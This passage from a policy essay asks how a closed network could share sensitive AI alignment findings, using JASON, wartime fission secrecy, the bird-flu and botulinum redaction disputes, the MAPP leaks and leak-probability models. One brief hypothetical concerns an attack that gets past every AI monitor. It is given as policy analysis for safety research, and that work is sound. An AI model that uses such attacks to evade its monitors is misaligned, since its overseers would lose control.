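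JASON was still active in 2026, with another contract change ahead. The nonprofit MITRE has managed it for years, under a contract due to expire on 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon looked for organisations interested in taking over, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. A separate order pays MITRE up to $7.0 million to support JASON until 28 February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). JASON has survived these disputes largely because several agencies want its advice. A closed network funded by a single company or government would lack that protection if it refused a member its funder wanted.

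### How well JASON has kept secrets

The accounts by Finkbeiner, Aftergood and POGO describe no case of a member leaking a classified finding. There may have been none, but a member who quietly told a colleague would leave little trace, and an agency that discovered a theft might classify the discovery. The evidence suggests that JASON has had no publicly known major leak, but it can't show how often members leak.

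JASON's members did not leak the secrets that are known to have got out. The Pentagon Papers came from Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst outside JASON who had access to the government's own history of the war. Any sponsor that receives a report can also leak it, however careful its authors are. The laser guide star became public because other scientists rediscovered it independently, which members' discretion could not have prevented.

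JASON is also small, with about 70 scholars according to the 2026 notice. That figure probably includes senior advisers whom Finkbeiner's count of 30 to 40 left out. By Conjecture's formula, 70 people who are each 99% reliable have about an even chance of keeping every secret. JASON's members have good reason to be more reliable than that, because they passed government background checks, work on classified material in guarded rooms, and can go to prison for disclosing it.

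### What an alignment network couldn't copy

A closed network of companies and universities would have to rely mainly on contracts, dismissal and damage to reputations. Trade secret law could punish some leaks, but its reach varies by country, and a company may not want to sue because a public lawsuit would draw attention to the finding. The US government can vet all of JASON's members and prosecute any of them, but no single authority could do that for a network with members in San Francisco, London and Beijing.

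The work would also differ from a JASON study, which answers a limited question and ends with a report to the sponsor. Alignment research is cumulative, so a team that wants to improve a method for detecting deception needs the earlier results, the code and an account of what failed. More people therefore need to know a finding as others build on it. Restricting each finding to a short list of people would make it safer but would also stop much of the research that the network exists to support.

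JASON's professors seldom compete with the agencies they advise. An alignment network would include companies selling rival models, and a lab that criticised a competitor's method might also copy it. University researchers have less to gain from copying, but many would be reviewing secrets in the field where they publish. A physicist who spends the summer on a weapon can return to unrelated research, but someone who has read a company's unpublished work on interpretability can't forget it when choosing their next interpretability experiment.

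Part of the arrangement could still work. A network could invite academics to spend a few weeks criticising closed findings, let them choose their own successors, and leave them free to publish the rest of their research. Before the academics see any findings, they and the network would need to agree in writing which later projects that access would rule out. Otherwise the academics might avoid whole subjects to be safe, or face accusations of leaking whenever they published a similar idea of their own.

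## What happened when scientists tried to share a result with vetted readers only?

Physicists in 1939, virologists in 2011 and botulism researchers in 2013 each tried to keep a result from the public while letting trusted colleagues use it. The physicists failed at first but succeeded in 1940, after war had changed their minds about secrecy. The virologists published their influenza papers in full, partly because nobody built the system meant to deliver the details to vetted readers. The botulism researchers withheld a genetic sequence for 14 months, which delayed scientists who could have checked whether the toxin was as dangerous as it seemed.

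### Szilard's appeal for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard started worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, when he thought of a chain reaction, in which a particle hits an atomic nucleus, the nucleus releases two more particles, and those hit further nuclei. In 1935 he suggested a closed network in which physicists would share dangerous results only with nuclear researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work and that the secrecy was alien to science.

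In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each fission released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed to act. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

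Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and had asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would circulate the manuscripts among themselves.

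The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr, the most eminent of them, doubted that the secret would last but went along. Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he expected somebody to break the pact and take the credit, which could cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, not from Fermi or Bohr. He also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

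Joliot replied to Weisskopf that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington result was harmless and that the scientists there had since agreed to cooperate, but Joliot still published. Smyth instead blames a letter that *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account. In either case, the organisers had asked for silence before everyone had agreed to it.

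Columbia then released its papers, so the embargo lasted only a few weeks. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany sent two separate warnings to their government, and a British physicist decided to warn the British government.

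### The committee that held papers back

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld a paper of his own in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also asked the government committee on uranium for a fund to compensate young physicists, who couldn't make a name for themselves without publishing. He got no fund, only an admiral's suggestion that the scientists organise their own censorship.

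That spring Anderson and Fermi discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia asked him not to publish. German scientists later concluded from their own experiments, wrongly, that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding it meant that the Germans had to measure the absorption themselves and had no published result to correct their mistake.

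Another important result got out because its authors did not recognise it as sensitive. In late May, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June *Physical Review* published a letter by the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but hadn't connected their work with fission.

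Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a voluntary system. Journal editors sent papers about fission to his committee at the National Research Council, and the committee mailed them to other physicists for comment. It cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his system covered all American fission research, with no government participation.

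Breit's committee had a much easier task than Szilard had in 1939. It needed only one country's journals to cooperate, and nearly all important American physics papers went through *Physical Review*. German troops were also overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. As the bomb project grew, the government took over keeping it secret. In 1945, after the bombs had revealed the project's existence, the Smyth report made the outline of the work public.

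The embargo was easy to notice. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium, so he knew what the journals should have contained. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

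The Soviet government recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after its intelligence services had confirmed the Western project, according to a profile by Scientific Russia. His letter may therefore have mattered less than the spies did. Soviet scientists had also been alerted by open papers before anyone was alerted by the gap in the journals. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued from research published mostly abroad that a chain reaction was possible in one type of uranium. Flerov inferred from the gap that there was a secret and what it was about, but he couldn't learn the figure for carbon that way.

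### The influenza papers and the system nobody built

By May 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, two teams funded by the US government found that the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Health officials needed to know that such a change was possible, but the details might help somebody cause a pandemic.

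The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 officials announced the board's advice that the journals should print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get those details separately. The government accepted this advice and promised to set up a secure system. The authors reluctantly agreed, and *Science* and *Nature* voluntarily delayed the papers.

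By March 2012, officials were telling the board that legal and security obstacles ruled out sharing the papers with only some people, as GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports. One obstacle was export law, because the authors had given up the exemption for openly shared research by agreeing to limit access. When the board met to reconsider its advice, the international experts it consulted could read the revised papers only under special US and Dutch licences and on paper copies they had to return.

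A US agency would have found it hard to run the system because anyone can request unclassified government records under freedom-of-information law, and the agency needs a legal ground to refuse. Classifying the papers would have avoided that problem, but it was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories. US policy on fundamental research offered no option between classification and open publication, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*.

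Nobody wanted the job either. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to take it on. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, list decisions that somebody would have had to make:

- who would store the restricted information;
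- how to assess researchers who asked for access, including those who entered the field later;
- what penalty would deter readers from passing it on, or from publishing work that revealed it;
- how to share it across borders without breaking treaties.

Other countries also had reasons to object. Those with outbreaks supply virus samples under an agreement that they will share in the benefits of the research, and some might stop sending samples if the United States decided who could see the results. In February 2012, 22 scientists and officials from 11 nations met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication.

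The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, that they might help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could be misused directly, and that health agencies could not yet make much use of it.

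Michael Imperiale, another member, told GBH that having to choose between full publication and none was one big reason for the reversal. Berns agreed that it had mattered, though the official findings don't list the missing system among the reasons. New information had probably changed some members' view of the danger too. The majority still urged the government to create a way to share sensitive results selectively, because it expected more of them soon.

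*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government required an export permit before he sent the revised version to *Science*. Once he had submitted it, the American journal would have had a constitutional right to publish it. Fouchier argued that his work was basic science, which the rules exempt, but he applied for the permit under protest, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). *Science* published the paper on 22 June.

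The restriction lasted more than four months for one paper and six for the other, counting from the December announcement. During that time, reviewers, officials and invited experts saw the manuscripts, but the wider group of flu researchers who were supposed to get the details never did. *Nature*'s editors then ruled out redacting papers or limiting access to selected readers in future, while the editor of *Science* supported an international system for readers with a need to know. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a more recent proposal, still recommends building secure platforms with tiered access.

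### The botulinum toxin that outsiders could not check

In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin, found in bacteria from a baby with botulism. Scientists knew of seven types, the last discovered in 1970, and had antitoxins for all of them. The California team said none of the available antitoxins neutralised the new toxin, which it called type H. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put genetic sequences in a public database, but it let the team withhold this one until somebody developed an antitoxin.

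The authors and the journal decided to withhold the sequence, though readers could easily have thought that the government had. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an editorial in the journal said that the authors had consulted several agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence. The Department of Health and Human Services denied this. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) says that officials had spoken with one of the authors but had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

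Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, several of whom had served on the NSABB, praised the journal in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013) for doing what the board had recommended for the influenza papers. But they also asked questions that nobody had settled before publication: who would count as a responsible scientist, how such people would get the sequence, and whether the restriction would ever expire.

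In practice, Stephen Arnon, the senior California researcher, decided who got access. He turned down key government agencies as well as academics. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked repeatedly for the sequence. According to Rummel, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin, which Rummel took to mean that scientists in Iran might misuse the sequence (KNKX, 2014).

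Outsiders could still criticise what the team had published. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) questioned whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked. The bacteria made two toxins at once, which complicated the tests, and Johnson thought the published results already suggested a hybrid of known types. But to settle the question, other laboratories needed the bacteria.

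The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, waited two years to get samples of the bacteria. Its scientists and colleagues in Wisconsin then found that the botulinum toxin was a hybrid of types A and F. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that an antitoxin already in the national emergency stockpile protected mice against it. The CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed that the California researchers had seen a different result because they used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker.

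The claim that had justified the secrecy, that no antitoxin worked against the hybrid, was wrong. The original alarm still had some basis, since existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the standard toxins, depending on the product, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*.

Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after learning of the CDC's early results. They had to work it out again from the bacteria. By then, California had handed control of the strain to the federal government. The state explained that it rarely found anything with national security implications and had seen no immediate threat.

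The journal's condition for release was partly self-defeating, because withholding the sequence and the bacteria from other laboratories made it harder for them to develop or test an antitoxin. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, and add that the worst plausible misuse was a terror weapon, not a global catastrophe. They think at least limited disclosure may have been better. Fouchier suggested instead that the team could have published nothing until an antitoxin was ready. That would have avoided the argument over the sequence, but most botulism experts would not have known there was a result to check.

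Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, thought the journal was right to publish a warning without the sequence. But CIDRAP reported that he thought the team should have shared the bacteria sooner and the sequence confidentially, under the contracts that laboratories already use to exchange samples. He also proposed that a third party with no stake in the research handle such data, or that a clause require their release by a set date.

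### What to settle before the first sensitive finding

Keim's proposals would suit a closed network for alignment findings, where a company could easily end up in California's position. Suppose a company discovers an attack that gets past every monitor it has tried. It warns the other members but withholds the details until someone builds a monitor that stops the attack. A rival may already have such a monitor but can't find out without the details. A better rule would let a neutral custodian send the attack to two or three members within days and report whether their monitors caught it. The company that found the attack shouldn't be the only one deciding who may test it, because its rivals are often best able to prove it wrong.

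Before it has a finding to restrict, a network should choose an organisation as custodian to store findings, decide who qualifies to read them and agree on penalties. In the influenza dispute, the manuscripts were finished before a distribution system existed, and the promise to build one lasted about three months. The network should also get legal advice on which foreign members would need export licences and whether a government member could be forced to release what it receives. Each restriction should have an end date that the custodian can extend only for a stated reason.

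The network would also have to recruit the groups most likely to make the same discovery, since Joliot's refusal defeated an agreement that most others had accepted. Competitors will want proof of who was first, and Szilard's plan to deposit papers with journals would still provide it if the custodian recorded each submission date and published it with the paper when the restriction ended. Junior researchers would need credit sooner, such as confidential references that describe their restricted work to employers inside the network.

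Screening has to begin early too. The National Institutes of Health, which funded both influenza teams, didn't learn that the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their papers. By then Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta. After the dispute, the agency checked 785 of its projects on listed pathogens and toxins and classed ten as dual-use research of concern. An alignment network might also find few sensitive projects, but it couldn't rely on one check at the start, because some dangerous results come as a surprise, and it couldn't rely on authors to recognise them. McMillan and Abelson would have needed a reviewer who knew about Turner's unpublished paper, so the people who screen new work must be able to see the restricted findings.

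Even a well-run embargo can give away its subject, as Flerov's reading of the journals showed. If several well-known researchers stop publishing on a topic in the same month, rival developers will have a good idea where to look. Members could make the change less obvious by continuing to publish harmless results on the topic, but before restricting anything, the network would need to decide which results are harmless.

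## How do closed groups leak, and how fast?

Secrets leave closed groups in four main ways. A member objects to the secrecy and goes public, a member secretly works for someone else, someone is careless, or a thief breaks into the organisation with the weakest security. Leaks can happen quickly. In April 2026, outsiders began using a restricted AI model on the day its developer announced it. A simple formula relates the risk of a leak to the size of the group, but nobody has good data on how often members leak.

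### Four routes out

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, objected to what he was supposed to keep secret, and in 2013 he gave journalists documents about PRISM, a programme that collected internet users' data on a huge scale. Objectors often complain through official channels first. Thomas Drake, an earlier critic inside the NSA, alerted Congress before he leaked to a newspaper (Hagen 2022, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*). Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he exposed bad forensic science at the FBI. A network that takes such complaints seriously could therefore prevent some leaks, though not those by outsiders like John Gilmore, who released Merkle's paper.

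Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. He later moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb, and described its design to a Soviet courier weeks before the first test in 1945. British security officers had investigated him more than once and cleared him. He confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found references to him in Soviet messages. Because Fuchs understood the work, he could write it down himself and didn't need to steal documents.

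Many alignment researchers will change jobs, though few are likely to be spies. A researcher who moves from one AI company to another takes along what they learned from a closed network. If the new employer is not a member, the researcher may be tempted to use a restricted training method there, or may use it without remembering where it came from.

Even a small group of senior people can leak through carelessness. In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to a chat of fewer than 20 members in which officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. Goldberg read the planned timings about two hours before the first bombs were due, and nobody seems to have noticed he was there.

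Thieves look for the weakest organisation that has what they want. In 2016, hackers broke into an Australian aerospace subcontractor with about 50 employees, only one of whom looked after its computers. Some of its systems still had default passwords such as "admin". The hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it about the F-35 fighter jet and restricted under US arms export rules. If a network sends a finding to both a large AI company and a university group of six people, thieves could steal it from the university group.

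The leaks that become known quickly are a poor sample of all leaks, because objectors want publicity while spies and thieves try to avoid it.

### The SharePoint attacks

Microsoft runs a network similar to the one alignment researchers have proposed. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells selected security companies about flaws in its software before it releases fixes, so they can protect their customers sooner.

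At least one member has broken the rules. In March 2012, attack code appeared for a flaw that Microsoft had just repaired. According to SecurityWeek, the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which suggested that the leak came from someone in the programme. Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) confirmed that partners had received details of the flaw in advance under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Two months later, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies had breached the agreement and had been removed from the programme. Without the markers, Microsoft might have found the leak much harder to trace.

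The 2025 case is less clear. In May of that year, at a hacking contest in Berlin, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft notified MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Cyber Security News. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to 7 July as well. Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reports that the security company Check Point also saw attempts that day, before the fixes or any technical details were public.

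Hackers got into the systems of hundreds of companies and government agencies, according to ProPublica. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had commissioned JASON's plutonium study. Microsoft blamed two groups that work for the Chinese state and a third that is probably based in China.

The suspicion is that a MAPP member passed the warnings on. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company that is a member, called this "the likeliest scenario". The dates fit, because the first notice went out 13 days before the attacks began, which left time to build and test an attack. The notice of 7 July is a less likely source. The attacks began that day, so the attackers would have had only hours to use it.

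Other explanations are possible. ProPublica found that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years and had recently fixed bugs in the version that hackers attacked. That gave them an opportunity to leak, but it isn't evidence that any of them did. Attackers could also have discovered the flaws independently. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, argues that Microsoft's response appears to confirm that China sends MAPP information to its hackers. That claim is too strong, since a company may restrict access as a precaution.

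Microsoft investigated a possible leak from its early-warning programme for software flaws and limited what it shares with companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The programme had about a dozen Chinese members. Microsoft used to provide sample attack code before it released fixes. These members now get only a general written description, when the fixes come out, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

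Vetting can't prevent leaks caused by reporting laws, because a company may pass on a finding even if every employee is loyal. FDD notes that Chinese law requires software companies to tell a government ministry about newly discovered flaws. A closed network would need to check for such laws in every member's country. But excluding the affected members can hurt their customers, as Microsoft's restriction did by taking away the early protection these companies could have offered.

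### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model the day it was announced.

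One member of the group worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly got in with that person's credentials. The members had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access, so it may have learned about the group from journalists, two weeks after the group got in. It had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web.

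IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* says the group worked out the model's web address using data from an earlier breach at Mercor, a separate company. If so, data stolen from one supplier helped outsiders get in through another, but the source is a security vendor's blog, which is weak evidence.

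If 40 companies each gave 50 to 100 employees access to the model, 2,000 to 4,000 people could use it, not counting contractors. A closed network that counted only its member organisations would likewise underestimate how many people have access to its findings.

The Mythos group gained the use of a model, which is different from learning a finding. Anthropic can revoke access to a model and, as far as anyone has reported, the group never had the weights. But nobody can make a researcher forget a training method, and some jailbreaks are short enough to memorise. A finding is easier to protect in one respect, because it can stay on paper in a locked room if its readers are willing to work there, whereas customers have to reach a model over a network.

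### How the risk grows with membership

Conjecture's formula gives the chance that everyone in a group keeps a secret, but it says nothing about time or theft. A fuller version needs three quantities: the number of people who know the secret, *N*; the average number of leaks per person per year, *r*; and the average number of successful thefts from the member organisations per year, *h*. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is:

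1 − exp(−(*rN* + *h*)*t*)

The sum *rN* + *h* is the expected number of leaks per year. The exponential term is the chance of no leaks in *t* years.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.001, or one leak per 1,000 people per year, and *h* is 0.05, or one theft every 20 years. A person with this leak rate is 99.5% likely to keep the secret for five years. But in a network of 50 such people, the expected number of leaks is 0.05 a year from members and 0.05 from theft, or 0.5 in total over five years. The chance of at least one leak in that time is 39%. With 500 people, it is 94%.

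| People who know | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance within five years | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 26% | 11.6 years |
| 50 | 10% | 39% | 6.9 years |
| 150 | 18% | 63% | 3.5 years |
| 500 | 42% | 94% | 1.3 years |

For a small group, theft matters more than the number of members. Even if no member ever leaked, theft alone would create a 22% chance that findings get out within five years, so cutting the group from 50 people to 10 removes less than half of the risk. For a network of 500, better computer security makes little difference unless fewer people know each finding. Halving the theft rate would lower the five-year risk only from 94% to 93%.

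The theft rate also depends on how many organisations hold a copy. An *h* of 0.05 could mean five organisations that each suffer a theft once a century on average. If 20 such organisations held the finding, *h* would be 0.2, and the five-year chance of a leak from the same group of 50 people would rise from 39% to 71%. Under these assumptions, adding one organisation's computers is as risky as adding ten people. A university group may therefore be safer to admit if its members read findings on a system run by someone else.

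### An estimate from exposed secrets

The leak rate *r* is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. His formula for a group of constant size is:

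*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

Here *L* is the chance that the secret is out by year *t*, and *p* is the chance that any one person reveals it in a given year. The formula has no separate term for theft. For a small group, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is almost equal to *pN*, so the two formulas give nearly the same result for leaks by members.

Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. He could then work backwards to the lowest *p* that fitted the case:

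- PRISM: 30,000 people and six years, which gives about 4 leaks per million people per year.
- The Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which US health officials left Black men untreated even after penicillin became available: 6,700 people and 25 years, which also gives about 4 per million.
- Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI: 500 people and six years, which gives 245 per million.

The illustrative *r* of 0.001, or 1,000 per million, is about four times Grimes's highest estimate and nearly 250 times his lowest. For 500 people over five years, the chance that at least one member leaks is 1% at his lowest rate, 44% at his highest, and 92% at an *r* of 0.001.

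Grimes's rates are probably too low, as he intended, because he counted whole workforces. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If 1,000 knew, the rate becomes 123 per million. At the FBI, he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, the rate is about 4,400 per million, well above the illustrative rate.

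Hagen makes the same objection to the headcounts. He also argues that Grimes should have dated the Tuskegee secret from 1932, when the researchers began deceiving the patients, not 1947. Counting 40 years would lower the rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million, a small change compared with the uncertainty about who knew. A more serious problem is that the Tuskegee researchers published results in medical journals throughout. They hid the truth from their patients but not from other doctors, so the case is weak evidence of how long a closed group can keep a finding secret.

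Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the paper, fixed an error in the equations for groups whose size changes. The original equations allowed the chance that a secret had come out to fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. The corrected version adds up the risk over time. For a one-off secret whose holders average 40 years old at the start, the chance of exposure within ten years now passes 5% at about 1,328 people, rather than around 650. The results for groups of constant size didn't change.

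The correction matters for a closed network because people who leave still know what they learned. Suppose ten members of the same network of 50 leave every year and are replaced. The network always has 50 members, but after five years 100 people know the finding. With an *r* of 0.001 and an *h* of 0.05, adding up the risk year by year gives a 46% chance of a leak instead of 39%.

Grimes's formula has another flaw, though it matters only for huge groups and makes little difference for a few hundred people. It treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the number of leaks in that year, so the number can never exceed one. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses essentially the same lowest leak rate but counts in weeks. For 2.1 million telecoms workers, its model reaches a 95% chance of exposure after 20 weeks, while the same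 calculation in years gives three years.

### Linked leaks and missing secrets

Both formulas assume that leaks are independent, but members of a network share employers, contractors and grievances. If the network suppressed evidence that a popular model was dangerous, dozens of members might become angry in the same week. A leak rate estimated in quiet years would be far too low. The Mythos case also suggests that the risk isn't constant. With 3,000 users and the illustrative rates, the formula gives less than a 1% chance of a leak on the first day. One case can't refute the formula, but the announcement probably made people curious enough to go looking.

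Links between members can also make a leak less likely than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all networks have a loyal culture and their members never leak, while members of the other half leak at twice the average rate. A network of 500 people then has about a 50% chance of a leak by a member within five years, instead of 92%, because all the leaks happen in the badly run half. For members, the kind of network they have joined therefore matters more than the average rate.

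Secrets that never came out are missing from Grimes's data, which could make his leak rates too high. He acknowledges this but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. Hagen replies that nobody can know how many secrets have survived. Undetected leaks are also missing, which lowers his rates. All three of Grimes's cases involved an objector who wanted the public to know. A spy like Fuchs could have passed on the same secrets for years without appearing in the data.

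The cases also concern wrongdoing, which gives people a moral reason to speak. A member who agrees that a jailbreak is dangerous has little reason to publish it. But members may have a financial reason to leak commercially valuable findings, since a company might pay a researcher very well for a method that halves its training costs.

Hagen also disputes Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Technical findings are different, because a stranger can check them. Someone who receives a leaked jailbreak can test it on the model without having to trust the leaker.

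MAPP, a real network that shares technical findings, offers a rough check on the formula. Between its start in 2008 and 2025, it had one confirmed breach and two suspected ones, which were linked to a 2021 attack on Microsoft's email software and the later SharePoint attacks. That is about 0.06 leaks a year counting only the confirmed breach, or 0.18 counting all three, close to the total of 0.1 assumed in the formula for 50 people. However, MAPP is much larger, with members that include many of the world's security companies, and Microsoft may have missed some leaks.

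But MAPP doesn't have to keep secrets for long. Members first hear of a flaw about two weeks before it is fixed, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. At 0.1 leaks a year, a finding has about a 0.4% chance of leaking in two weeks, compared with 39% in five years. Short embargoes also give outsiders less time to make the same discovery independently.

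## How soon do outsiders find the same thing?

A closed network can lose a secret without any leak, because outsiders may make the same discovery. Academics matched GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography within two to six years, while IBM knew of an attack on ciphers by 1974 that wasn't published until 1990. Studies of serious software flaws mostly estimate a 6% to 22% chance that someone else will find a given flaw within a year. When outsiders are close to making the same discovery, keeping a network small does little to prolong its secrecy.

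### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In 1970 James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, argued in two secret papers that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. He called the idea "non-secret encryption" and used the term in both titles (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*). His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, a version of what later became RSA.

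Malcolm Williamson described another method in a top-secret paper in 1974. Two people each choose a large secret power, raise the same number to it, divide the result by the same large prime and publish the remainder. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to work back from the remainder to the power. Each person then combines their own secret with the other's published number, and both arrive at the same key.

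Diffie and Hellman reached the same method independently. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history, they presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976 but couldn't yet make it work. In July, Ellis wrote in another classified paper that they had little idea how to make it work, but a month later they had succeeded. On 15 October, Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, concluded in a memo that non-secret encryption was no longer a secret.

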